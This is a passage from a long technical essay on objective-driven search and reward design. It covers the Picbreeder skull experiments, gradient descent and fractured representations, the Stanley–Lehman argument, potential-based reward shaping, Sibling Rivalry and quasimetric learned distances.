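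This explanation is plausible for the eye, but the other results fit it less well. The simple pattern came from a random network of the size that Picbreeder starts with, so it had no ancestors that selection by score could discard. Yet six of the 20 runs failed. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right structure and let evolution change only the five connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in a median of 135 generations. Much of the difficulty with this target seems to come from changing the network's structure along with its weights.

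The network sizes raise a similar doubt. Woolley and Stanley show the best network from each of ten runs per target, and all of these have between 15 and 34 connections. That is far more than the simple pattern needs but only about half as many as the original skull's network has. If the method tends to produce networks of about that size, its solutions for the simple pattern would look bloated even if the objective had no effect on size.

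The comparison with Picbreeder is also uneven. The 1,110 pictures are only those on the line that led to the skull, and leave out everything else users bred on the site. Nobody had chosen a skull as the goal in advance, and any of a vast number of recognisable pictures would have counted as a success. Woolley and Stanley accept that breeding the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person. They argue that such a system should be judged by whether it regularly produces interesting things. That standard is reasonable for Picbreeder, but it means the experiment compares finding one specified picture with finding any good one, and doesn't show that a search without the objective would have found the skull.

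Some later work kept the target but changed the search method. According to Earle and colleagues, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) found that adding quality-diversity methods helps a search reach Picbreeder images.

### Gradient descent reaches the skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of target with gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. NEAT changes a network at random and checks whether the picture has improved. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights together in the direction that reduces it.

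Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with regular layers, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its output and the skull image at 256 × 256 pixels. The resulting image looked identical to the original. The method also reproduced a butterfly and an apple.

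This undercuts part of the 2011 argument. Woolley and Stanley had written that no image comparison, however good, could reward the stepping stones to these pictures. Mean squared difference is one of the crudest comparisons available, yet it led to the skull without passing through a doughnut or a dish. Likeness to the target was a poor guide for NEAT's mutations but a good one for gradient descent in a densely connected network. Altenberg's bit strings were a similar case, because his score trapped a search that used mutation but was easy for one that used crossover.

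The change of network also mattered. On the original skull network, which has far fewer connections, gradient descent got stuck in a local optimum in all three attempts. Kumar and colleagues derived the layered version's size and mix of functions from the bred network, which could have given away part of the answer, but they report that training also worked on networks that used only one standard function throughout.

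Gradient descent still needed the finished skull image, because it measures error by comparing every pixel with the target. Picbreeder's users had already found that image, much as Dawkins had to supply the line from *Hamlet* before his program could find it. Someone looking for a new invention has no finished version to use as a target.

### What the trained network lacks

Kumar and colleagues argue that gradient descent reproduced the picture with a poorly organized network. Every neuron in these networks has a value at each pixel, so its output can be drawn as an image. In the bred skull's network, symmetrical patterns appear early and persist through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained skull's network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the image match only in the final output.

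They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The ideal is the opposite, a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

Changing a single weight makes the difference visible. In the bred skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the bred apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained skull produces only meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues picked the examples that show each network at its best, but they also published the full set. Changing many weights at once in random directions gave the same contrast.

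The criticism has therefore shifted since 2011. A search rewarded for likeness to its target can reach it, but the resulting network is a poor starting point for anything else. Woolley and Stanley had already made this second point about their bloated solutions. Kumar and colleagues make it too, but say they are not arguing that Picbreeder's search is superior to conventional training.

The two networks were under different pressures, however. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that Picbreeder favours networks whose mutations people find compelling. If nearly every mutation had ruined a picture, users would have had little to continue with. Gradient descent received a single picture and no information about which variations would be useful. The comparison shows that how closely a network's output matches a picture is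 a poor indicator of how well the network can develop further. That is a fault in this objective, and another objective might not share it.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested such an objective on the butterfly. They trained a second network alongside the first to compress each neuron's pattern into two numbers and reconstruct it. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones. The main network had to minimise

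pixel error + 0.1 × reconstruction error.

The second network learned only from the quarter of each pattern that it reconstructed best. If it had learned from the whole pattern, it might have adapted to the irregular parts, and the main network would have been under less pressure to remove them.

In successful runs, the neurons' patterns became visibly more regular and more often symmetrical. Sheppard and colleagues say the results were not always consistent, because they depended partly on the random starting weights. The trained networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and the patterns were judged by eye. This evidence is encouraging but limited. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) similarly reports that gradient descent finds well-organised networks for such pictures only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

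Lehman and Stanley both co-wrote the butterfly paper, and it marks a clear change in their position. In 2011, Stanley and Woolley had described their results as the systematic failure of objective-driven search. Sheppard and colleagues write that the 2025 paper had hinted that good representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but that gradient descent may be able to learn them with the right extra term. Their method keeps the objective and adds that term to it.

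Lehman and Stanley tested whether the quality of a representation matters in practice by looking at forgetting. In one example, the function y = |x|, a well-organised network could compute k|x|, using a single weight k for the slope on both sides of zero. Training it on positive x alone, first towards a steeper slope and then back again, changes k and then restores it, so the negative side also returns to normal. An ordinary trained network has no such shared weight, so the same training can distort the negative side. In experiments with this function and with Picbreeder networks, the well-organised networks forgot substantially less, provided the changes fitted the network's organisation and were not too large.

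Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but that could be because it was better organised or just because it had seen more examples of addition.

Removing the objective is not enough to reproduce Picbreeder's results. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and let vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, choose the parents. By default, the models tended to breed dozens of minor variations on the same form and to restart repeatedly from the same ancestors. Giving them 1,000 different personalities brought the variety of pictures close to that of the human archive, but 10 to 20% of the pictures were then uninterpretable patterns. Picbreeder's success seems to have depended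 heavily on its users, who disagreed about what was interesting and were good at recognising it.

### From pictures to ambitious goals

Stanley and Lehman made their general argument in a 2015 book. FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a page of reading notes named after the book, reproduces long passages from it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Invention and discovery are searches, and a searcher gets from one possibility to another by way of stepping stones.
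2. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually do not resemble it.
3. A measure of progress towards the goal rewards resemblance, so it passes over these stepping stones.
4. People who pursue an ambitious goal by such a measure are therefore likely to miss it.
5. A search that collects whatever is new or interesting keeps the stepping stones, and it will find valuable things, though nobody can say in advance which.

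They conclude that the greatest achievements become less likely when people make them objectives.

Stanley and Lehman concede in the book that setting a goal as an objective makes sense when it is only one stepping stone away. They also acknowledge that novelty search has limits. In hundreds of random mazes, it failed more often as the mazes became more complicated, although searching by distance deteriorated much faster. They infer that no method can reliably reach a particular distant goal.

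The concession makes the argument harder to test, because a defender can reply to any successful plan that its goal must have been only one stepping stone away. The book comes close to this reply when it calls any problem without deception trivial, on the grounds that its stepping stones would be obvious. A fair test would have to settle how ambitious a goal is before anyone knows whether the plan worked, for example by counting the separate problems people would have to solve.

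The fourth premise also does not follow from the third, because one can pursue a goal without rewarding resemblance to it. A chess program with a tablebase wins endings in which it makes almost no visible progress for long stretches, and A* gets around a wall by examining cells further from the goal. Both methods can pursue the goal throughout because they have a model that gives the result of each move.

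In *Confusing the goal and the path*, adamShimi (2022) describes the same mistake in everyday reasoning. Someone who wants a simple theory starts requiring every draft to be simple, which turns a constraint on the goal into a constraint on the path. Someone who wants to win at a game may avoid strong opponents, and so not learn from them. The post also lists incoherent ideas that helped produce coherent theories, including Newton's early calculus and Bohr's model of the atom. Woolley and Stanley's score constrained the path in this way by requiring every ancestor of a skull to look like a skull.

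If this diagnosis is right, one can keep the goal and stop requiring each step to resemble it. But some constraints on the path help. A commenter on the post replied that starting with a simple model is often a decent way to reach a simple theory. Picbreeder's networks also started small, and Kumar and colleagues think this partly explains why users came across basic regularities such as symmetry so early.

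### Vacuum tubes, engines and the Moon

The book supports its second premise with examples from the history of technology. Early computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes. The Wright brothers needed an engine, but the first engines were not built for aircraft. Microwave ovens came from radar equipment, after Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. The book generalises from these examples to the hypothesis that almost no prerequisite of a major invention was invented with that invention in mind.

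These examples do show that important components often come from unrelated work. Charles Babbage's experience with computers supports the point. He designed a general-purpose calculating machine made of gears in the 1830s and never managed to build it. A century later, engineers could use electrical parts from the telephone and radio industries. (They did not strictly need vacuum tubes, as Konrad Zuse's programmable Z3 of 1941 ran on telephone relays.)

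But the examples were found by looking backwards from successes. Anyone who traces an invention back far enough reaches a time when nobody had thought of it, so some of its ancestors are bound to have had other purposes. This doesn't show that aiming at the invention would have failed, because nobody was aiming at it then. To show that, one would need to know how often people reached the ambitious goals they set and how often undirected work led to something comparable.

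The later stages of the same histories involved a lot of planning. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, to calculate artillery tables. The Wright brothers spent years trying to fly. When their gliders produced less lift than expected, they built a wind tunnel and measured about 200 model wings. The tunnel looked nothing like an aeroplane, but they built it because they wanted to fly. When no manufacturer could supply a light enough engine, their mechanic built one.

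The Moon landing is a clearer case of a distant goal reached by planning. When President Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, the United States had launched one astronaut, on a 15-minute flight that did not reach orbit. NASA's plan required two spacecraft to meet and dock near the Moon, so crews practised docking in Earth orbit in 1966. By straight-line distance to the Moon, those flights made almost no progress. The hypothesis about prerequisites also fits this case poorly, because Robert Goddard published a paper in 1919 that discussed sending a rocket to the Moon, and he launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. The book's view still has some support, since much of the money for large rockets came from missile programmes.

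The search for gravitational waves shows how people can cross a plateau by planning. Rainer Weiss worked out the main design for a detector in 1972. The first version of LIGO, the American observatory that grew out of such designs, observed from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. The upgraded version made the first detection in 2015. Counting detections would have shown no progress for more than forty years. Physicists could still tell they were getting closer, because they could predict from theory roughly how faint the waves would be and measure the noise remaining in the instrument.

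Successes of this kind are as selective a sample as the book's examples, because many well-funded plans have failed and people remember them less. They refute the claim that distant goals cannot guide work towards them, but they don't show that planning usually beats exploration. In each case, the planners knew enough physics to work out what they needed next, even when it did not resemble the goal.

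### Planning with limited computation

The searches in the picture and maze experiments used no such knowledge. NEAT chooses parents by their own scores, without predicting what their descendants might become. The results show that a search of this kind can do badly when its score is distance from the goal, but they provide much less evidence about a searcher that can plan.

A planner whose only objective was to reach its goal would still often look for novelty, because new places can provide useful information. A robot that could plan might explore an unfamiliar corridor to find out where it went, even if it led away from the goal. Some optimisation methods already choose their next trial partly for the information it could provide. Novelty is then a means to the goal, and the planner can stop exploring once it has enough information.

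Planning takes computation, sometimes far too much. Suppose a user had wanted to plan the skull from the beginning by choosing one of 15 pictures in each of 74 generations. There are 15^74 such sequences of choices, or about 10^87, and nobody had a model that could predict which crescent would lead to a skull. Then a search that takes little computation and keeps whatever looks interesting may well find more than a planner that runs out of time. Evolution has produced most of its successes, including bacteria, without explicit long-term planning.

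If undirected search is better in some setting, a planner who knows this has a reason to use it there. This works well when the goal is broad. Someone who wants recognisable pictures of any kind could set up a site like Picbreeder and wait. It is much less useful to someone who wants one particular skull, because an undirected search may never produce it. And if the undirected part produces nearly all of the result, the plan may consist of little more than deciding when to stop.

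## The bicycle that rode in circles: rewarding progress

The maze and picture experiments scored each candidate once, at the end of its run, whereas reinforcement learning can score every move. A program, the *agent*, observes its current state, chooses an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an attempt, or *episode*. Many versions give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

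The simplest reward is given only when the agent reaches the goal. It states the task correctly, but every attempt that misses the goal gets the same reward, so the agent starts on a plateau. On the walled grid from the route-finding example, an agent choosing among its four moves at random would get round the wall in the minimum 12 moves about once in 84,000 attempts. Even after a success, it would have to work out which moves had helped.

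An agent can learn from a single kind of reward if that reward comes often enough. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle by steering and leaning, with a penalty for falling over as its only reward. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was seven metres, so the penalty came quickly each time. Learning to balance took about 500 falls on average. A distant goal is harder to learn from, because an untrained agent may never reach it.

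### Paying for steps in the right direction

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, also wanted the agent to ride to a goal. They used *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to a task whose real reward comes only at the end. Their first version rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

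If the goal lies outside such a circle, one half of each lap brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer and the other half takes it the same distance away. The agent was rewarded for the first half and was not penalized for the second. The distance measurements were accurate, and the fault was in how the reward was calculated from them.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. An agent starts 5 steps from its goal on a line. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and a reward of 1 for each step closer. There is no penalty for stepping away. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

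| Behaviour | Reward for steps closer | Reward for arriving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Back and forth for 100 steps | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Back and forth, arriving on step 99 | 52 | 10 | 62 |

Raising the reward for arriving would not solve the problem. If the reward were 100, the best plan would still be to go back and forth for 94 steps before arriving.

Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.95, going straight to the goal is worth 12.7 and going back and forth is worth 10.2. With γ = 0.99, going straight is worth 14.5 and going back and forth is worth 31.9. A designer could therefore test the bonus at γ = 0.95, see the agent reach the goal, and then get an agent that goes back and forth after raising γ to 0.99.

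### Paying the difference in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard remedy. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal and we leave out discounting for now (γ = 1), a step closer earns 1 and a step away loses 1. Going straight to the goal still earns 15, but going back and forth for 100 steps earns 0. Arriving on step 99 earns 52 − 47 + 10 = 15, the same as going straight there. The agent no longer gains by delaying, but it doesn't gain by hurrying either, because the original task gives 10 whenever it arrives.

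With discounting, the individual payments look less tidy. For γ = 0.9, the straight route earns:

| Move (distance before → after) | Extra payment | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 → 4 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 4 → 3 | 1.3 | 1.17 |
| 3 → 2 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| 2 → 1 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 1 → 0 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Total | | 5.00 |

If the agent first steps closer and back again, it still earns a positive reward for the loop, as in the old fault: 1.4 − 0.45 = 0.95. But the loop also delays everything after it by two steps, which reduces the value of the 5.00 for the straight route to 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. The total is therefore unchanged at 0.95 + 4.05 = 5.00. The delay also reduces the value of the reward for arriving, so the detour makes the agent worse off overall.

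The total is the same for every route because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over a route s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The agent cannot change its starting state, so it can affect the sum only through where and when the episode ends.

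The theorem of Ng and colleagues states that a policy is optimal with these payments exactly when it is optimal without them. Klassen gives a short proof. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. This quantity satisfies

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the immediate reward and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives the same equation for the shaped task, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Every action available in a state loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction works for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original.

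The proof requires the potential to depend only on the state, and the payments to use the same discount factor as the task. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an end state that yields no further reward. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also safe.)

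### What must hold when an episode ends

One term, γ^N Φ(s_N), remains at the end of the route, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

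The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ also does this when an episode stops at a step limit, although the same state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it. In the undiscounted example, going back and forth for 100 steps now gives a total reward of 5, because the reward for the last move is 0 − (−4) = 4 instead of −1. Going straight to the goal gives 15, so the difference is 10, as in the original task.

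The rule can lead an agent into bad endings early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small rooms with a strip of lava that ended the episode. They scaled the potential to run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. When an agent was halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same shaping total, so the lava is never the best choice, but an agent has to learn that. With straight-line potentials, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

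### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes which policies are best, but doesn't guarantee that a learner will find one. The cancellation that makes shaping safe also limits how much it can help. If every episode from the same start earns the same shaping total, a learner that uses only totals gets no guidance from shaping. For example, an evolutionary search that ranked robots by total reward would rank them the same with or without it. Shaping can help only a learner that uses the individual rewards given during an episode.

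Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates with shaping rewards as it would without them if it started with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects. The ideal guess is each state's true value under the best policy. Ng and colleagues tested estimates based on Manhattan distance, but on grids without walls, where that distance is the length of the shortest route. Each step carried a penalty of 1 and a move succeeded only 80% of the time, so they divided the distance by 0.8 to estimate the total penalty for reaching the goal.

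On the walled grid, suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and the potential is minus the Manhattan distance. At (2,0), in front of the wall, the initial estimate is −4, but the true value is −10. An agent that stores a separate value for each cell can correct this, because each visit to the pocket behind the wall lowers the estimates there until the way over the top looks better. Greedy best-first search escapes similarly, by examining the whole pocket first.

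Many current agents instead use a neural network as their policy, and training makes the actions that recently did better than expected more likely. PPO, a common training method, works this way. If no recent attempt has got round the wall, the attempts provide no evidence that the detour leads to more reward, and training can settle on a policy that stops at the wall.

### Learning from pairs of attempts

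In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied this trap with a simple reward. An attempt scored 1 if it reached the goal, and otherwise minus the distance from its final state to the goal. Unlike the shaping rewards above, this one keeps the final distance in the total, so failed attempts rank by how close they ended to the goal. Reaching the goal still scores highest, but an agent may have to accept lower scores first.

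Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. Each attempt treats the place where the other ended as an "anti-goal" to avoid. An attempt that ends at s without reaching the goal g earns

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)),

where ḡ is the anti-goal and d is the distance. On the walled grid, suppose one attempt ends at (2,0), in the pocket. The table shows what the other would earn for ending at different cells, with d as straight-line distance:

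| Final cell | Reward from distance alone | Reward with (2,0) as anti-goal |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| (2,1) | −4.12 | −3.12 |
| (2,2) | −4.47 | −2.47 |
| (2,3) | −5.00 | −2.00 |
| (3,3) | −4.24 | −1.08 |
| (4,3) | −3.61 | 0.00 |

Distance alone penalises the climb beside the wall, while the paired reward rises along the whole path over it. The paired reward would also favour some useless endings, such as (2,10), far above the wall, which earns −0.77. But once both attempts end there, each attempt's ending is the other's anti-goal, and the distance to the goal brings them back towards the goal.

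The method also chooses which attempts to learn from. Of each pair, it always uses the one that ended farther from the goal. It uses the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or the two ended within a set threshold of each other. In other cases, learning from the closer attempt would train the agent to return to the local optimum.

Trott and colleagues tested the method in a maze for a moving point and in a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged "ant", with five runs per method:

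| Training method | Point maze, runs that found the goal | Ant maze, runs that found the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus for surprising outcomes | 1 | 2 |
| Relabelling failures as successes at other goals | 1 | 3 |

The last two methods received a reward only at the goal. The three relabelling runs that found the goal in the ant maze never reached a high success rate. Each method had only five runs, but the first two rows still differ sharply.

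The result of their third task is more surprising because the task has no wall. The agent moved around a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and had to switch some on to match a target picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, the same measure that led straight to the target in the 20-bit example. The agent could have reached the target without ever increasing this distance, yet PPO with the distance reward never made progress. Early in training, the agent switched pixels almost at random, and most of those it switched on should have stayed off, so it soon learned not to switch any. Randomized local search avoids this problem on bit strings because it evaluates each flip separately and undoes the bad ones, whereas the PPO agent generalized from the average result of its switches.

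Sibling Rivalry overcame this problem too, and it worked in a Minecraft building task where an agent given the plain distance reward had learned not to place blocks. But in long U-shaped mazes, where almost every position is farther from the goal than the dead end is, its success depended on choosing the threshold carefully. The method also requires control over where attempts start, which is easy in a simulator but harder with a real robot.

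### Other deceptive point mazes

In *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, Segal and Sipper (2022) tested an agent that moved as a point and had an obstacle with a pocket between it and the exit. In one version of the task, the agent's score fell at every step by its straight-line distance from the exit and rose by 10,000 when it got there. In the other, the score fell by 1 per step. They evolved neural networks for both versions, with 40 trials of each method.

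The genetic algorithm did much worse with the distance reward than with the constant penalty, so for this search misleading guidance was worse than no guidance. Novelty search was unaffected because it ignores the reward, but it had trouble improving a route once it had found one. The best solutions in the deceptive version came from a hybrid that chose some parents for novelty and others for reward, and shifted towards novelty whenever the best reward stopped rising. This supports Lehman and Stanley's suggestion that an objective can refine what novelty search finds.

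Penalising movement away from the goal prevents circling, but the agent can still get stuck. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) used a maze in which the reward is the change in straight-line distance to the goal. The agent has to begin by moving away and losing reward, which creates a local optimum that is hard to escape. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) rewards a simulated ant for its speed towards the goal and penalises it for moving the other way, with a three-block wall deliberately placed on the direct route. The ant learns to walk from the reward, and the wall then tests whether a method can explore beyond what the reward favours.

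### A potential that knows about the walls

The length of the shortest open path should make a better potential if the problem is a misleading distance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with PPO on 9 × 9 rooms, each divided by a wall or a strip of lava with one opening. The agent had no memory and saw only a small square of cells around it. The simulator used the full map to compute the potential during training, but the trained agent had to cross new rooms without a map, so a wavefront planner could not simply replace the agent.

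The table shows the results for lava rooms, with ten runs per condition. The first two columns give the average success rate over all of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of early training episodes that ended in lava.

| Extra reward | Success, 7 × 7 view | Success, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53% |
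| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Reward for getting closer, no charge for moving away | 0.00 | not tested | 8% |

The bonus in the last row repeats the mistake made with the bicycle, since it rewarded moving closer to the goal without penalizing moving away. All 20 runs with this bonus, ten of them in rooms with an ordinary wall, failed to learn the task, and the trained agents went in loops in nearly every episode. The straight-line potential used the same distance but penalized moving away. It avoided complete failure but gave no clear advantage over no extra reward.

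The shortest-path potential helped because the main difficulty was finding the opening. After the earliest stage of training, most failed attempts without shaping ran out of time before crossing the lava line. The potential's advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view but clearer with the smaller one.

An accurate potential did not always help. In rooms with an ordinary wall, agents with the larger view did well without shaping, so there was little to improve. With the smaller view, 3 of 10 shortest-path runs never learned the task, while every run without shaping did. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time earned more total undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal.

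Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small rewards for standing still caused the failures. In the five-step example with γ = 0.9, waiting at distance 5 gives a reward of 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 per step. These rewards do not change the best policy, but they might mislead a learner. When the researchers added a constant to the potential to turn the rewards into small penalties, 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. The experiment shows that an accurate potential can fail, but it used only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, so it does not show how often this happens.

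In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, drones flying through clutter at 9 metres a second succeeded in 44% of attempts when the reward used shortest-path distance, and in none when it used straight-line distance. The reward did not follow the exact potential formula, so the result is better evidence for using shortest-path distance than for the theorem. Calculating such distances usually requires a map, but some researchers learn them from data instead.

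*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures progress along open paths, but only from where an attempt ends, so going back and forth earns nothing extra. Half of the maximum reward is for the share of the shortest route completed, and the other half is for reaching the goal, with a deduction for a longer route. On the walled grid, an attempt that ended in the pocket at (2,0) would earn 0.08, and one that ended at the top of the wall would earn 0.21.

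### Rewarding progress in language-model agents

A language-model agent may search files, run programs or question a user over many turns before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Paying for progress along the way is tempting for the same reason as with the bicycle. Suppose a coding agent earned a point whenever a failing test passed and lost nothing when a passing test failed again. It could collect points indefinitely by breaking and repairing the same line. With the number of passing tests as the potential, each break would cost what the repair earned. (Whether passing the tests is what the user wants is a separate question.)

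*UserRL* (2025) compares ways of rewarding individual turns for agents that talk to users. One gives every turn the same reward, while another credits each turn with the discounted rewards that follow it. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) rewards individual tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes, using a copy of the policy that sees extra information. None of these schemes is based on differences in a fixed potential, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that they preserve the best policy.

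*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps the guarantee by assigning a potential to the whole history of an interaction. As before, the discount must match the task's, and the potential must be zero at the end. The potential may also vary from turn to turn. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* describes the guarantee as applying to a fixed potential, but Grześ cites earlier work showing that a changing one can be safe under mild conditions. The potentials still cancel in the sum if the value added when the agent enters a state equals the value subtracted when it leaves.

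## Learned distances: why near goals are easier than far ones

The shortest-path distance that helped agents cross small rooms came from a simulator's map. A robot arm that folds shirts has no such map, and nobody can write a formula for the number of movements left when one sleeve is folded and the collar is creased. But a neural network can learn to predict how much time is left from recordings of earlier attempts, which show how long the job took from each stage.

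### Learning from recorded attempts

The simplest approach is to predict the number of *steps to go*. If a recorded attempt reaches its goal at step 400, the camera image from step 100 gets the label 300 and the image from step 390 gets the label 10. Each state can also be paired with any later state as its goal, so these 400 steps provide about 80,000 state-goal pairs with a known number of steps between them.

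Such a prediction estimates how long the people or robots in the recordings took, which may be far longer than the shortest route would take. It also covers only journeys that one of them completed.

A second approach can join journeys together. The remaining cost from a state is one move more than the lowest remaining cost among the states it leads to:

d(s, g) = 1 + min d(s′, g),

where g is the goal and the minimum is over the next states s′. A program starts with rough guesses and repeatedly replaces each one with the right-hand side, calculated from its other guesses. Suppose one recording runs from the kitchen to the hall in 30 steps and another from the hall to the front door in 20. No recording runs from the kitchen to the door, but the updates combine the two and give 50. Reinforcement learning usually stores the cost with a minus sign, as a *value* to maximise. A network that takes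 both the state and the goal as inputs is a *goal-conditioned value function*.

If the learned costs were exact, there would be no local optima, because some move would always lower the cost by one, as with the wavefront planner or a chess tablebase.

Greedy search still chooses correctly if every estimate is off by less than half a step. If the remaining cost is d, the next state on a shortest route has a true cost of d − 1, so its estimate is below d − 0.5. Any other next state has a true cost of at least d, so its estimate is above d − 0.5. But to stay within half a step, an estimate must be accurate to within 5% at 10 steps from the goal and to within 0.1% at 500.

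### When the way back is longer

Manhattan and straight-line distance are the same in both directions, but remaining cost often isn't. Suppose a robot can drop from the top of a ledge to the bottom in one move, while the way back up has five moves, over four stairs. A symmetric distance that respects the cost of the drop can put the bottom at most one move from the top. The table compares the true costs of reaching the top with the largest symmetric distances that exceed no single move's cost:

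| Position | True remaining cost | Symmetric distance |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 5 | 1 |
| First stair | 4 | 2 |
| Second stair | 3 | 3 |
| Third stair | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth stair | 1 | 1 |

A greedy robot at the bottom would stay there, because the learned distance to the top is greater from the first stair. This creates a local optimum that the true distance does not have.

In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) avoid this with a *quasimetric*, a distance that may differ between the two directions. The distance from any state to itself must be zero, and the distance from one state to another can't exceed the total distance through a third. They prove that the lowest costs of reaching every goal from every state form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the lowest costs in some task. Restricting a network to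 quasimetrics therefore excludes many wrong answers but not the right one.

Their training rule makes the distances between randomly chosen states and goals as large as possible, while keeping the distance across each recorded move no larger than the move's cost. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, which can separate only by the length of the shortest chain. In the ideal case, the learned distance is exactly the remaining cost. A distance that stays within the limit on every move also never exceeds the cost of any route, so A* could use it as an admissible heuristic. In practice, their training enforces the limit only on average, which weakens both guarantees. The derivation also assumes that a move always has the same result.

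They tested the method on MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The data came from random driving. The scores below are for networks trained to reach any goal, and 100 is the score of a planner with an exact model of how the car moves.

| Method | Top of the hill | Nine chosen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric, new training rule | 95.9 | 85.6 |
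| Symmetric distance, new training rule | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric | 96.3 | 85.5 |

Q-learning is the standard method based on repeated updates like the one above. Symmetry made no difference for the hilltop but lowered results by 12 points on the other goals. The new training rule did no better than Q-learning when both used a quasimetric, so on this problem the form of the distance mattered more than how it was learned. On harder tasks with a simulated robot arm, the new rule clearly outperformed standard training with a quasimetric.

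### The signal fades with distance

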